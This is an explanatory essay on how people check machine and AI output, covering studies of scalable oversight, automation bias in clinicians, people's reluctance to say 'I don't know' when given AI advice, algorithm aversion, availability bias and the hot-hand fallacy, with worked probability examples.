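Suppose a chatbot claims that a court would admit a second-hand statement as evidence because an exception to the hearsay rule covers it. The checker looks up the exception, finds that it exists, and reads about cases where courts applied it. But she would have found the same material even if the exception didn't cover this statement, so finding it shouldn't change her confidence in the claim. To test the claim, she needs to look up the exception's conditions and check whether this statement meets them.

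Finding nothing against a claim can also mislead her. Suppose the chatbot is right 75% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 3 to 1. If the answer is right, her search will turn up nothing against it. If the answer is wrong, her search will expose the mistake with probability *s*. After a search that turns up nothing, the odds should be

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\frac{3}{1-s}$$

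If her searches expose 30% of mistakes, she should now be 81% sure of the answer, but she will be 94% sure if she thinks they expose 80%.

Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer, because some searches miss the mistake. But this shouldn't happen on average. Each finding *E* changes the logarithm of her odds by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. If she knows how likely each finding is when the answer is right and when it is wrong, then

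$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}\;\middle|\;\text{wrong}\right]\le 0$$

Averaged over wrong answers, research should lower a checker's log odds that the answer is right, or leave them unchanged, no matter how confident she was beforehand. If checkers' average confidence in wrong answers rises after research, they are misjudging the evidence they found.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

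*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports such a rise. The paper is about scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation involving Lojban, an invented language.

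For each question, participants first rated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and rated again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final rating. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

Half of the participants also received six research questions, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. This group ended up with 73% of answers right, compared with 74% for the others. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but the questions are unlikely to have improved accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the questions did worse, at 72% against 74%. There was no clear difference among the 39 people in the second wave.

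Each participant spent about 16 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question. Someone who copied the model's answers would have been right 75% of the time.

The research helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. By the end, the odds they gave the model's answer had grown by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But after the research, both groups were also more confident in the model's wrong answers.

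Participants' explanations help show why. One concluded that the AI must be right because nothing in the research had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The lack of any dispute would be strong evidence only if the research was likely to expose a mistake. Another couldn't follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because it is usually right. Deferring to the AI was reasonable, but failing to understand the material was no reason to become more confident in its answer.

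The model's research questions often gave poor guidance. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, only 55% were. Participants could spend all 20 minutes on the unhelpful ones and find only facts consistent with the wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but people may instead have overestimated how often their searches would expose a mistake. The researchers altered many of the questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the wording, which made searches less revealing than people were used to. Conservatism could also have contributed, if people gave the model's answer too little weight at first and kept moving towards it during their research.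 Everyone saw the model's answer before researching, so the experiment can't show whether people would have researched differently without an answer to confirm.

The researchers tested only simple aids, with non-experts and two-option questions. They caution that their results are weak evidence about stronger methods, such as having two models debate at length in front of a judge. Checkers may also do better when answers are easier to verify.

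### Beating the machine without checking it

A well-known earlier study, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had more encouraging results. People who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model working alone. Participants reported using tactics such as cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little sign that cross-examination had helped. In 399 attempts to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people did best when they sent no messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong.

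Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. Alone, she gets about 48% right (30 + 70/4). If she uses the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, she gets 72% (30 + 0.6 × 70), which is better than either would do alone, even if she never spots a flaw in the model's reasoning.

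This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If the model answers 90% of both kinds of question correctly, she adds only 3 percentage points, and if it correctly answers every question she can, she adds nothing. She also can't help find its mistakes on subjects she doesn't know, where people most need a check.

The message counts are only indirect evidence for this account, since people probably send more messages about harder questions. The reanalysis also found no link between message counts and accuracy on a second test, QuALITY, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Few of them could have known those answers already, so any benefit from the model on that test needs another explanation.

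Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four difficult questions after chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants only chatted with it, and they were right 69% of the time. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

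### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

To rely on the model only when you don't know the answer, you have to notice that you don't know it. A checker who can't tell whether a report is right can also say so and leave the question open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely admit they don't know when an AI supplies an answer.

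The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers had chosen details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Some people had no AI, and others could see the model's answers. The table shows the results when no money depended on the answers.

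| Experiment | How people got the AI's answer | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from the live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, from saved wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, with a confidence rating afterwards | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

The figures include blank and nonsense answers. The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of the five and comes from the only experiment the researchers had not registered in advance. The starting figure in experiment 2 may be low because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

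In the last three experiments, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up right answers or kept them from working out the right answers. People were also much more confident with the AI, at 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

Participants didn't know that the tool was almost always wrong, so they could have been relying on it sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its error rate rules this out. People can reasonably expect a language model to know about films, and the researchers found that more capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly. Someone who thinks an AI is probably right, and who loses nothing by being wrong, has no reason to say "I don't know".

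The researchers also ran versions of experiments 2, 3 and 4 with money at stake. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 3, the stakes reduced the average number of requests for the AI's help from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. People with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without it did so 41% of the time. By these figures, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents.

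People who are 76% sure of an answer should give it, even with money at stake, but these people were too sure. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so it is unclear how many people tried to check the AI.

### Who catches the errors?

The film questions were hard to check, but in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the data table was on the screen next to the software's figure. The researchers varied the task conditions to see what would make people better at checking.

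For half of the workers, the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. This made no clear difference to how well people judged the remaining seven. If a worker starts as if she had already seen the software get nine of ten figures right, three more correct figures should raise her estimate of its accuracy to 92% (12 in 13), and three wrong ones should lower it to 69% (9 in 13). Workers may have changed their estimates by less than this, which would be conservatism. But they may also have missed the errors, or read each table carefully enough that they had little need for an opinion about the software.

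The chance of a bonus didn't clearly help either. Half of the workers learned that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75, on top of the £1.95 everyone earned. The sum was small, and many workers may have thought they couldn't win it. They may also have been trying their best already.

When workers had to type in replacements, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy changed little or not at all.

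People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues had asked some of the workers six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures.

Sceptics may not be better checkers everywhere. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 20%. On average, the enthusiast would judge more figures correctly when fewer than a third of them are wrong.

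| | Share judged correctly if 4 in 7 figures are wrong | Share judged correctly if 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 75% | 75% |
| Enthusiast | 71% | 79% |

When the software is usually right, the enthusiast judges more figures correctly than the sceptic. The sceptic still catches more of the errors, so she may be the better choice if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

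In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half made by AI, along with guidance on which were real. Some people believed the guidance came from an AI and others believed it came from humans, but in both cases it was right only half the time. Among those who believed it came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who believed it came from humans, trust in other people made no difference.

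Guidance that is right half the time on a two-answer question is worthless, so people who give it any weight will tend to do worse. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the people who liked AI might have done best. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be especially likely to bias people. However, attitudes to AI and trust in humans are different traits, measured on different scales, and one may be a better predictor of whether a person follows advice.

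Neither team could randomly assign people's attitudes toward AI, so people who dislike AI may be better checkers for other reasons, such as being more careful in general.

### Clinicians who keep their own answers

People who already have their own answer may make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final diagnosis. Most of the studies used a simulated AI. The paper gives the total as 330 clinicians, although the four samples add up to 314.

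One of their measures, self-anchoring bias, compares two outcomes when the clinician's first answer is wrong and the AI is right. Let *a* be the number of times clinicians kept their wrong answer, *b* the number of times they switched to the right one, and *N* the total number of decisions. The measure is

$$\frac{a/(N-a)}{b/(N-b)}$$

When both outcomes are rare, the score is close to *a*/*b*. A score of 2 means clinicians rejected about two useful corrections for each one they accepted. The measure of automation bias has the same form, but covers cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It compares how often clinicians switched to the wrong answer with how often they kept the right one.

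| Study | Clinicians | Accuracy of the AI | Self-anchoring bias | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 6.94 | 0.02 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| All | 314 | | 2.00 | 0.19 |

Overall, clinicians rejected about two useful corrections for each one they accepted, but bad advice misled them only about once for every five times they resisted it. The endoscopy study supplied most of the decisions, so it largely determines these totals. One of the MRI figures, an automation bias of 0.02 for all the radiologists together, also looks wrong. When Campagner and colleagues divide the radiologists by experience and by whether they saw an explanation, every group's figure is between 0.06 and 0.22, so the overall figure can't be lower than 0.06.

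The radiologists had little reason to defer to the AI on MRI scans, so their self-anchoring score of 6.94 need not mean they were stubborn. On their own they were right 79% of the time, almost as often as the AI. If their errors and the AI's were independent, the AI would be right in about 52% of disagreements. A radiologist who couldn't tell which disagreements those were would lose little accuracy by always keeping her own answer.

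The clinicians reading heart traces were right 56% of the time on their own, compared with 70% for the AI. By the same calculation, the AI would be right in about 65% of disagreements. These clinicians had more to gain from the advice, and they accepted about half of the useful corrections. After seeing the advice but before seeing any explanation, novices had a self-anchoring score of 0.51 and experts had a score of 3.80. That difference is sensible if novices were less accurate.

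The two scores partly measure the same tendency in opposite directions. Someone who never changes her mind will have an automation bias of zero and an infinite self-anchoring bias, however good or bad the advice is. Participants in all four studies also gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and people may become attached to an answer once they have given it, as Joaquin's start-up experiment suggested.

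### Adding a second checker

If one checker misses too many errors, an organisation can hire another. In the earlier example of 1,000 entries with 50 errors, the first checker catches 40% of the errors and leaves 30. If a second checker also catches 40%, and her misses are independent of the first checker's, she will find 12 of the 30 and leave 18. But if the entries that misled the first checker also mislead her, she will find none of the 30.

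Most cases will fall somewhere in between. If each checker catches a share *c* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the number left is

$$50\left[(1-c)^2+\rho\,c(1-c)\right]$$

| Correlation between misses | Errors left if each catches 40% | Errors left if each catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 |

An organisation that assumes two checkers will each catch 80% of 50 errors, independently of each other, will expect 2 to remain. If each actually catches 40% and they miss the same ones, 30 will remain.

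Different checkers are likely to miss many of the same errors because some errors are harder to spot than others. The emissions workers, for example, caught 82% of slips such as confused digits but only 31% of errors about the accounting rules. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors are of each kind. One checker will leave about 22. A second, working independently, will reduce that to about 13, of which 12 will be errors about the rules. Someone who used the average catch rate of 56.5% and assumed independence would expect only 9 or 10 to remain.

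Showing both checkers the same machine answer could make the overlap worse. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot, which found that people who corrected a program's labels made more systematic errors than people who labelled text from scratch. They also warn that agreement between checkers can make data look better than it is. This can happen when both checkers accept the same wrong figure.

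### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

One criticism of experiments on machine advice is that they give people long series of tasks with no real consequences. A bored participant whose mistakes harm nobody has good reason to accept the machine's answer without checking it. She might check much more carefully if the report were about her own medication. If so, these experiments exaggerate how much people over-rely on machine advice.

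The film experiments give this criticism some support, since people asked for the AI's answer less often when mistakes cost them money. But tedium can't explain why people in those experiments stopped saying "I don't know", because they had only six questions. The emissions task had only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues thought it might have been too short to show the effects of fatigue. Recchia and colleagues asked 48 questions, but they spread the questions over weeks and chose people who had already completed a shorter version of the task. Much real checking is also long and dull, so a tedious experiment may represent it fairly well.

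Laboratory tasks can also overstate how well people catch errors, because these tasks usually contain far more errors than ordinary work does. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for one kind of object. They missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the same is true of machine reports, someone checking 1,000 entries that contain 50 errors may catch a smaller share of the errors than the emissions workers did, because more than half of the figures that counted in their task were wrong.

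## Do memorable failures distort people's sense of how risky a machine report is?

People who use a program every day rarely have statistics on how often it is wrong. They have to judge from the errors they remember, which may not be a fair sample of the errors it makes. In doing so they rely on availability, or how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested this in the ten studies of *Availability*.

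People can quickly estimate how much they would be able to recall. In one study, participants had seven seconds to guess how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess closely tracked the average number listed (a correlation of 0.93).

To test whether ease of recall could mislead people, Tversky and Kahneman played them recordings of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

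If people had judged only by what they could recall, they would have put the famous names at 59% of the list (12.3 of the 20.7 names recalled), when the true figure was 49%. But hardly anyone can hear the difference between 19 names and 20, so even a slight bias could have produced many wrong answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### Letters, and the feeling of ease

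In the paper's best-known study, 152 people judged whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this happened because it is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

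The choice of letters weakens this evidence. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five of their letters came from those eight. Someone who had noticed that most consonants are more common in first place, and guessed accordingly, would be wrong about all five. In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer reported studies with a wider range of letters. People's estimates broadly followed the real frequencies, without the bias that availability predicts.

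*The Availability Heuristic Revisited* raises a different objection, that the classic studies leave unclear whether people judged by how easy recall felt or by how many examples they recalled. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of retrieval as information*, separated the two by asking people to recall either six occasions when they had been assertive, which was easy, or twelve, which was hard. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of their own assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six.

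In another version, people could blame distracting music for their difficulty recalling examples. Those who recalled twelve examples then rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six (recounted in Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli, 1998). People seem to treat how easy recall feels as evidence unless they have a reason to discount it.

This result may not be reliable. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness study replicated. That one failure could be bad luck, but the other eleven successes make it harder to blame the sample.

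If the effect is real, staff asked to list a dozen mistakes their software has made could end up thinking better of it than if they had been asked for three.

### Errors that leave no memory

People can remember only the errors they notice. Some errors in machine reports are obvious, such as a company founding date of 2087, while others are easy to miss, such as a plausible sales figure from the wrong year.

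Suppose that among 100 reports, one contains a conspicuous error, which the reader has a 90% chance of noticing, and four contain quiet errors, each of which she has a 10% chance of noticing. On average, she will notice

$$1\times0.9+4\times0.1=1.3$$

errors, although there are five. Conspicuous errors will make up 0.9/1.3, or about 69%, of those she notices, but they are only 20% of the errors in the reports. She will therefore underestimate the total risk while overestimating the share of it that comes from conspicuous errors.

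Memory can widen the gap. If she remembers 90% of the conspicuous errors she noticed but only half of the quiet ones, she will remember about one error per 100 reports, and 80% of the errors she remembers will be conspicuous.

Only this last step is the kind of availability shown in the experiment with famous names. A reader with a perfect memory would still count 1.3 errors instead of five, because she never noticed the rest. She could correct for this by dividing the number of errors she noticed of each kind by her chance of noticing that kind. For quiet errors, 0.4 divided by 10% gives four. But she rarely knows those chances, because nobody tells her what she missed.

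The errors she misses are also the ones most likely to do harm, because she can correct the ones she notices. In this example she misses 3.7 errors per 100 reports, and 97% of them are quiet. Judging from her experience, she could even choose the worse of two programs.

| Errors per 100 reports | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 1 | 3 |
| Quiet | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Noticed | 1.3 | 2.8 |
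| Missed | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Program B makes fewer errors than program A, and the reader misses only a third as many, yet B seems more than twice as unreliable. If someone removed program A's conspicuous error, the reader would notice only 0.4 errors per 100 reports. She might then stop checking, although four of the five errors would remain.

### Failures in the news

People also hear about machine errors from colleagues and the news, and these errors tend to be conspicuous too. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. An invented case is fairly easy to expose, because the other side can look it up and find nothing. If a brief cites a real case that doesn't support its argument, someone has to read the case to discover the problem. A lawyer who remembers the stories about invented cases might check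 that every case exists but not whether it supports the argument.

News stories also give the number of failures without the number of uses. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings one year, and one in 500 contains an invented case. The next year they use it for 100,000 filings, and one in 1,000 does. The number of filings with invented cases rises from 20 to 100, so someone who judges by the number of stories will think the software has become much worse, even though its error rate has halved.

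A strong reaction to such a story isn't always a bias. Someone who didn't know that a chatbot could invent a court case learns something important from it. But it would be a mistake to treat the tenth similar story as equally informative.

The usual evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk concerns causes of death. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 111 students and 77 members of a women's civic organisation 106 pairs of causes, drawn from a list of 41. For each pair, people said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more.

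The students could usually pick the more common cause of death when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some striking mistakes. Only 20% chose strokes over accidents, although strokes caused 85% more deaths than all accidents combined, and only 32% knew that suicide was more common than homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that newspapers ran 9.6 times as many reports of homicide as of suicide. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate quiet ones, and suggested that this coverage was partly responsible.

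Pachur (2024) points out in *The perception of dramatic risks* that they never tested this pattern statistically. He classified 22 of the 41 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, then compared the original data with later data from Germany and Switzerland. For each country he ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates.

Dramatic causes received too much coverage in all three countries, but people clearly overestimated them only in the American data from 1978. When Pachur combined the datasets, the evidence favoured there being no difference in how people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes. He acknowledges that ranks can hide smaller distortions, so people may still have misjudged the sizes of the risks. His further analyses suggest that people relied more on deaths among those they knew than on the media.

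Neither study involved software, so they offer only an analogy for news about AI. If people discount news reports of deaths because they know the news is selective, they may also discount reports of AI failures. But they have less personal experience to rely on instead. People hear about it when a friend or relative dies of a stroke, which gives them some idea of how common strokes are, but perhaps nobody they know ever finds out when a program gives a plausible wrong figure. Relying on personal experience could keep people from overestimating how common the reported failures are, but it won't tell them about errors that nobody noticed.

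An experimenter could test how news of AI failures affects people by randomly assigning some of them to read such a story. She could then compare their estimates of a tool's error rate with its measured rate, and record whether they still used the tool. Surveys of public worry about AI can't replace this experiment, because people may worry about harms that have little to do with error rates.

### Losing confidence after seeing an algorithm err

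The best-known evidence that people react strongly to machine errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well past business students had done compared with their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data.

One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions and the students' true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and learned the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

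People who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. It missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for people, and would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where their average error was almost twice the model's.

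Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and a person's, and for 83% of them the model did better. Even those who saw the model do better were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so attachment to one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

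Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own predictions was about the same whether or not they had seen the results.

Some loss of confidence was justified, because people's expectations were far too high. Researchers asked 1,036 online workers how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

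| Exact ranks out of 50 | Expected by people with no experience | Expected by people who saw only that forecaster's results | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| The person herself | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

On this measure, seeing the results halved people's expectations of both forecasters, which doesn't suggest that they learned more from the model's errors than from their own. On the study's confidence scale, though, the model's rating fell clearly and the human's did not. Both expectations were still too high after people saw the results. That resembles the slow learning in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where people changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as far as they should have.

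Whichever measure is better, people who saw the model perform still expected it to rank more states exactly than they would themselves. Their main mistake was choosing the forecaster they expected to be right less often.

### Is memory the reason, or a different standard?

Availability could explain this if the model's mistakes came to mind more easily than a person's, perhaps because a machine's error is more surprising. But Dietvorst and colleagues didn't vary how memorable the mistakes were or ask people what they remembered. People also made their choice soon after seeing the results, when both sets of mistakes should have been fresh.

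The idea that people hold machines to a different standard fits the results better. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the study with the online workers, among those who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had. Memories of the model's errors might lower people's estimate of its accuracy, but they can't easily explain why people rejected a model they still thought was more accurate.

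People may have had a reason for this standard. They rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a person will learn from an error and a program will repeat it, the same error is a worse sign in the program. This reasoning is sensible when comparing a new employee with software that never changes, but it was a poor reason in these experiments because people got no feedback during the predictions that counted, so they couldn't learn from them.

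Dietvorst and Bharti proposed another possible reason in 2020, which is that people care less about each additional unit of error as errors grow. Suppose a miss feels as bad as the square root of its size. A model that always misses by 9 then scores 3 for badness. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 the other half scores only 2.5 on average, although her average miss is 12.5. Someone who feels this way will prefer the person, who has a chance of being perfect. This can't be the whole explanation, since people in the 2015 studies thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction.

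Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to modify a forecast doesn't make people forget earlier errors, so this finding also suggests that memory of those errors isn't the main obstacle to using an algorithm.

Later research has made algorithm aversion look less general than it did in 2015. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reviews this work and describes early findings as consistent but later ones as mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Germann and Merkle, for example, people choosing between a human and an algorithm to manage an investment cared mainly about returns. Some researchers have found that people prefer advice from an algorithm. Other studies suggest that people trust algorithms more with objective questions than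 with matters of taste.

In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou asked people to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Participants believed the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots. She found no sign that they favoured the answers they believed were human. This is evidence against a general dislike of machines, but the experiment tested how people react to a label, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues tested how people react to seeing a machine fail.

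How people learn of errors may also matter. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the right answer after every prediction, which made every error conspicuous. In the emissions experiment, workers had to find the errors themselves, and starting with three wrong figures made no clear difference to their later judgements. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use an algorithm if they didn't see its errors. If so, people may abandon a good program whose errors are easy to see and keep a worse one whose errors are hidden.

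The evidence that availability distorts beliefs about machine reports is indirect. The experiments with names and assertiveness varied how easily people could recall examples, but the examples had nothing to do with machines. The experiments on algorithm aversion used machines but didn't vary how easily people could recall the machines' errors. The calculation with conspicuous and quiet errors assumes that people judge by the errors they notice and works out what would follow, so it isn't evidence that they do.

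To test whether memory or a different standard for machines explains people's choices, an experimenter could give some of them a complete record of both forecasters' errors when they choose. If memory is the problem, the record should make them more willing to choose the better forecaster, but if they hold machines to a different standard, many will still choose the human.

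## When do people see patterns in machine output that are not there?

Apophenia is seeing a pattern in things that happened by chance. Even a reader who has a complete record of a program's errors can misjudge the program if she sees a pattern in random errors. She can make the same mistake about the data a machine reports, for example by finding a reason for a rise in sales that was only noise. Some writers think people also make this mistake about the text itself, when they take fluent prose as a sign that a mind produced it.

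### From early psychosis to ordinary chance

The idea comes from psychiatry. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad, in *The onset of schizophrenia* (1958), drew on records of soldiers who had acute episodes in 1941 and 1942. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* recounts that he called the first stage trema, a state of tension like an actor's before going on stage. Patients increasingly felt that whatever was happening was directed against them. In the next stage, apophany, a delusional meaning came to them as a revelation and relieved their dread.

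People now use "apophenia" much more loosely, for a mistake that healthy people make all the time, usually without any dread or sense of revelation. The statistical equivalent is a false positive, detecting an effect that isn't there.

Two common mistakes about chance belong here. One is the clustering illusion, in which people underestimate how uneven random data can be and so treat an ordinary cluster as meaningful. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about why flying bombs hit some districts more than others. In 1946 R. D. Clarke divided part of London into 576 equal squares, on which 537 bombs had fallen, an average of 0.93 per square. If the bombs fell at random, the chance of a square receiving *k* of them would be

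$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-0.93}\,0.93^{k}}{k!}$$

This predicts about 227 squares with no bombs and about 9 with four or more. Clarke counted 229 and 8.

The other mistake is the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect chance to correct itself, so that after four reds at roulette they think black is due. Both mistakes can come from the belief, described by Tversky and Kahneman in 1971, that even a small sample should closely resemble the whole it comes from. Someone who believes this expects a coin to alternate more than it does. After a run of heads, she will expect a tail if she knows she is watching a coin, but if she doesn't know what is producing the results, she may decide that the run is too long to be chance.

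Runs of identical results are more common than most people expect. Eight tosses of a fair coin have a 37% chance of producing four or more identical results in a row, and 20 tosses have a 77% chance. If a program is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 60% chance of making two errors in a row somewhere in 100 answers. A reader who sees such a pair may conclude that the program has gone wrong.

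### Do successes come in streaks?

The best-known research on streaks is about basketball. Nearly all players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 players from Cornell University. Most took 100 shots, from a distance where they should make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was a powerful and widely shared illusion, and most academics agreed for three decades.

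Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a flaw in that comparison. Their example is a person who tosses a fair coin three times and writes down only the tosses that come straight after a head.

| Sequence | Tosses written down | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
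| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely. In the six where there is something to write down, the average share of heads is

$$\frac{0+0+1+0+\tfrac12+1}{6}=\frac{5}{12}$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times, writes down each toss that follows a head, and calculates the share of those tosses that are heads. Averaged over the six possible sequences with a toss to write down, this share is about 42%, although the tosses are independent. Half of the eight tosses written down across those sequences are heads. The average is lower than half because it gives every sequence the same weight, so the two heads written down for HHH count for no more than the single tail written down for HTT.

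The same thing happens with longer sequences. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, should on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three straight hits than after three straight misses. The Cornell players shot 4 points better, which is 12 points above what chance predicts. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's shooting percentage, the average difference was 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. A 13-point difference is about the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16.

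Miller and Sanjurjo accept that fans could still be wrong about how strong the effect is. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, doubt that the data show a widespread effect. They found clear evidence of streaks in only one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. They conclude that the existing shooting experiments are too small to measure how streaky players are, and that nobody has measured people's beliefs in a way that allows a direct comparison. The hot hand is therefore no longer a safe example of a proven illusion, although nobody has proven that fans are right.

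The same statistical flaw can mislead someone reviewing software. Suppose a manager splits a program's log into short periods, calculates how often a correct answer was followed by another correct one in each period, and averages the results. The program will tend to seem less reliable after a correct answer, even if each answer is independent of the last.

Miller and Sanjurjo point out that a forecaster could exploit this by choosing when to predict. For example, a program might make a prediction only after a share price has risen, and always predict a fall. If prices move at random and someone scores the program separately for each three-day period, leaving out periods with no prediction, its average score will be 7/12, or 58%, even though each prediction has only an even chance of being right.

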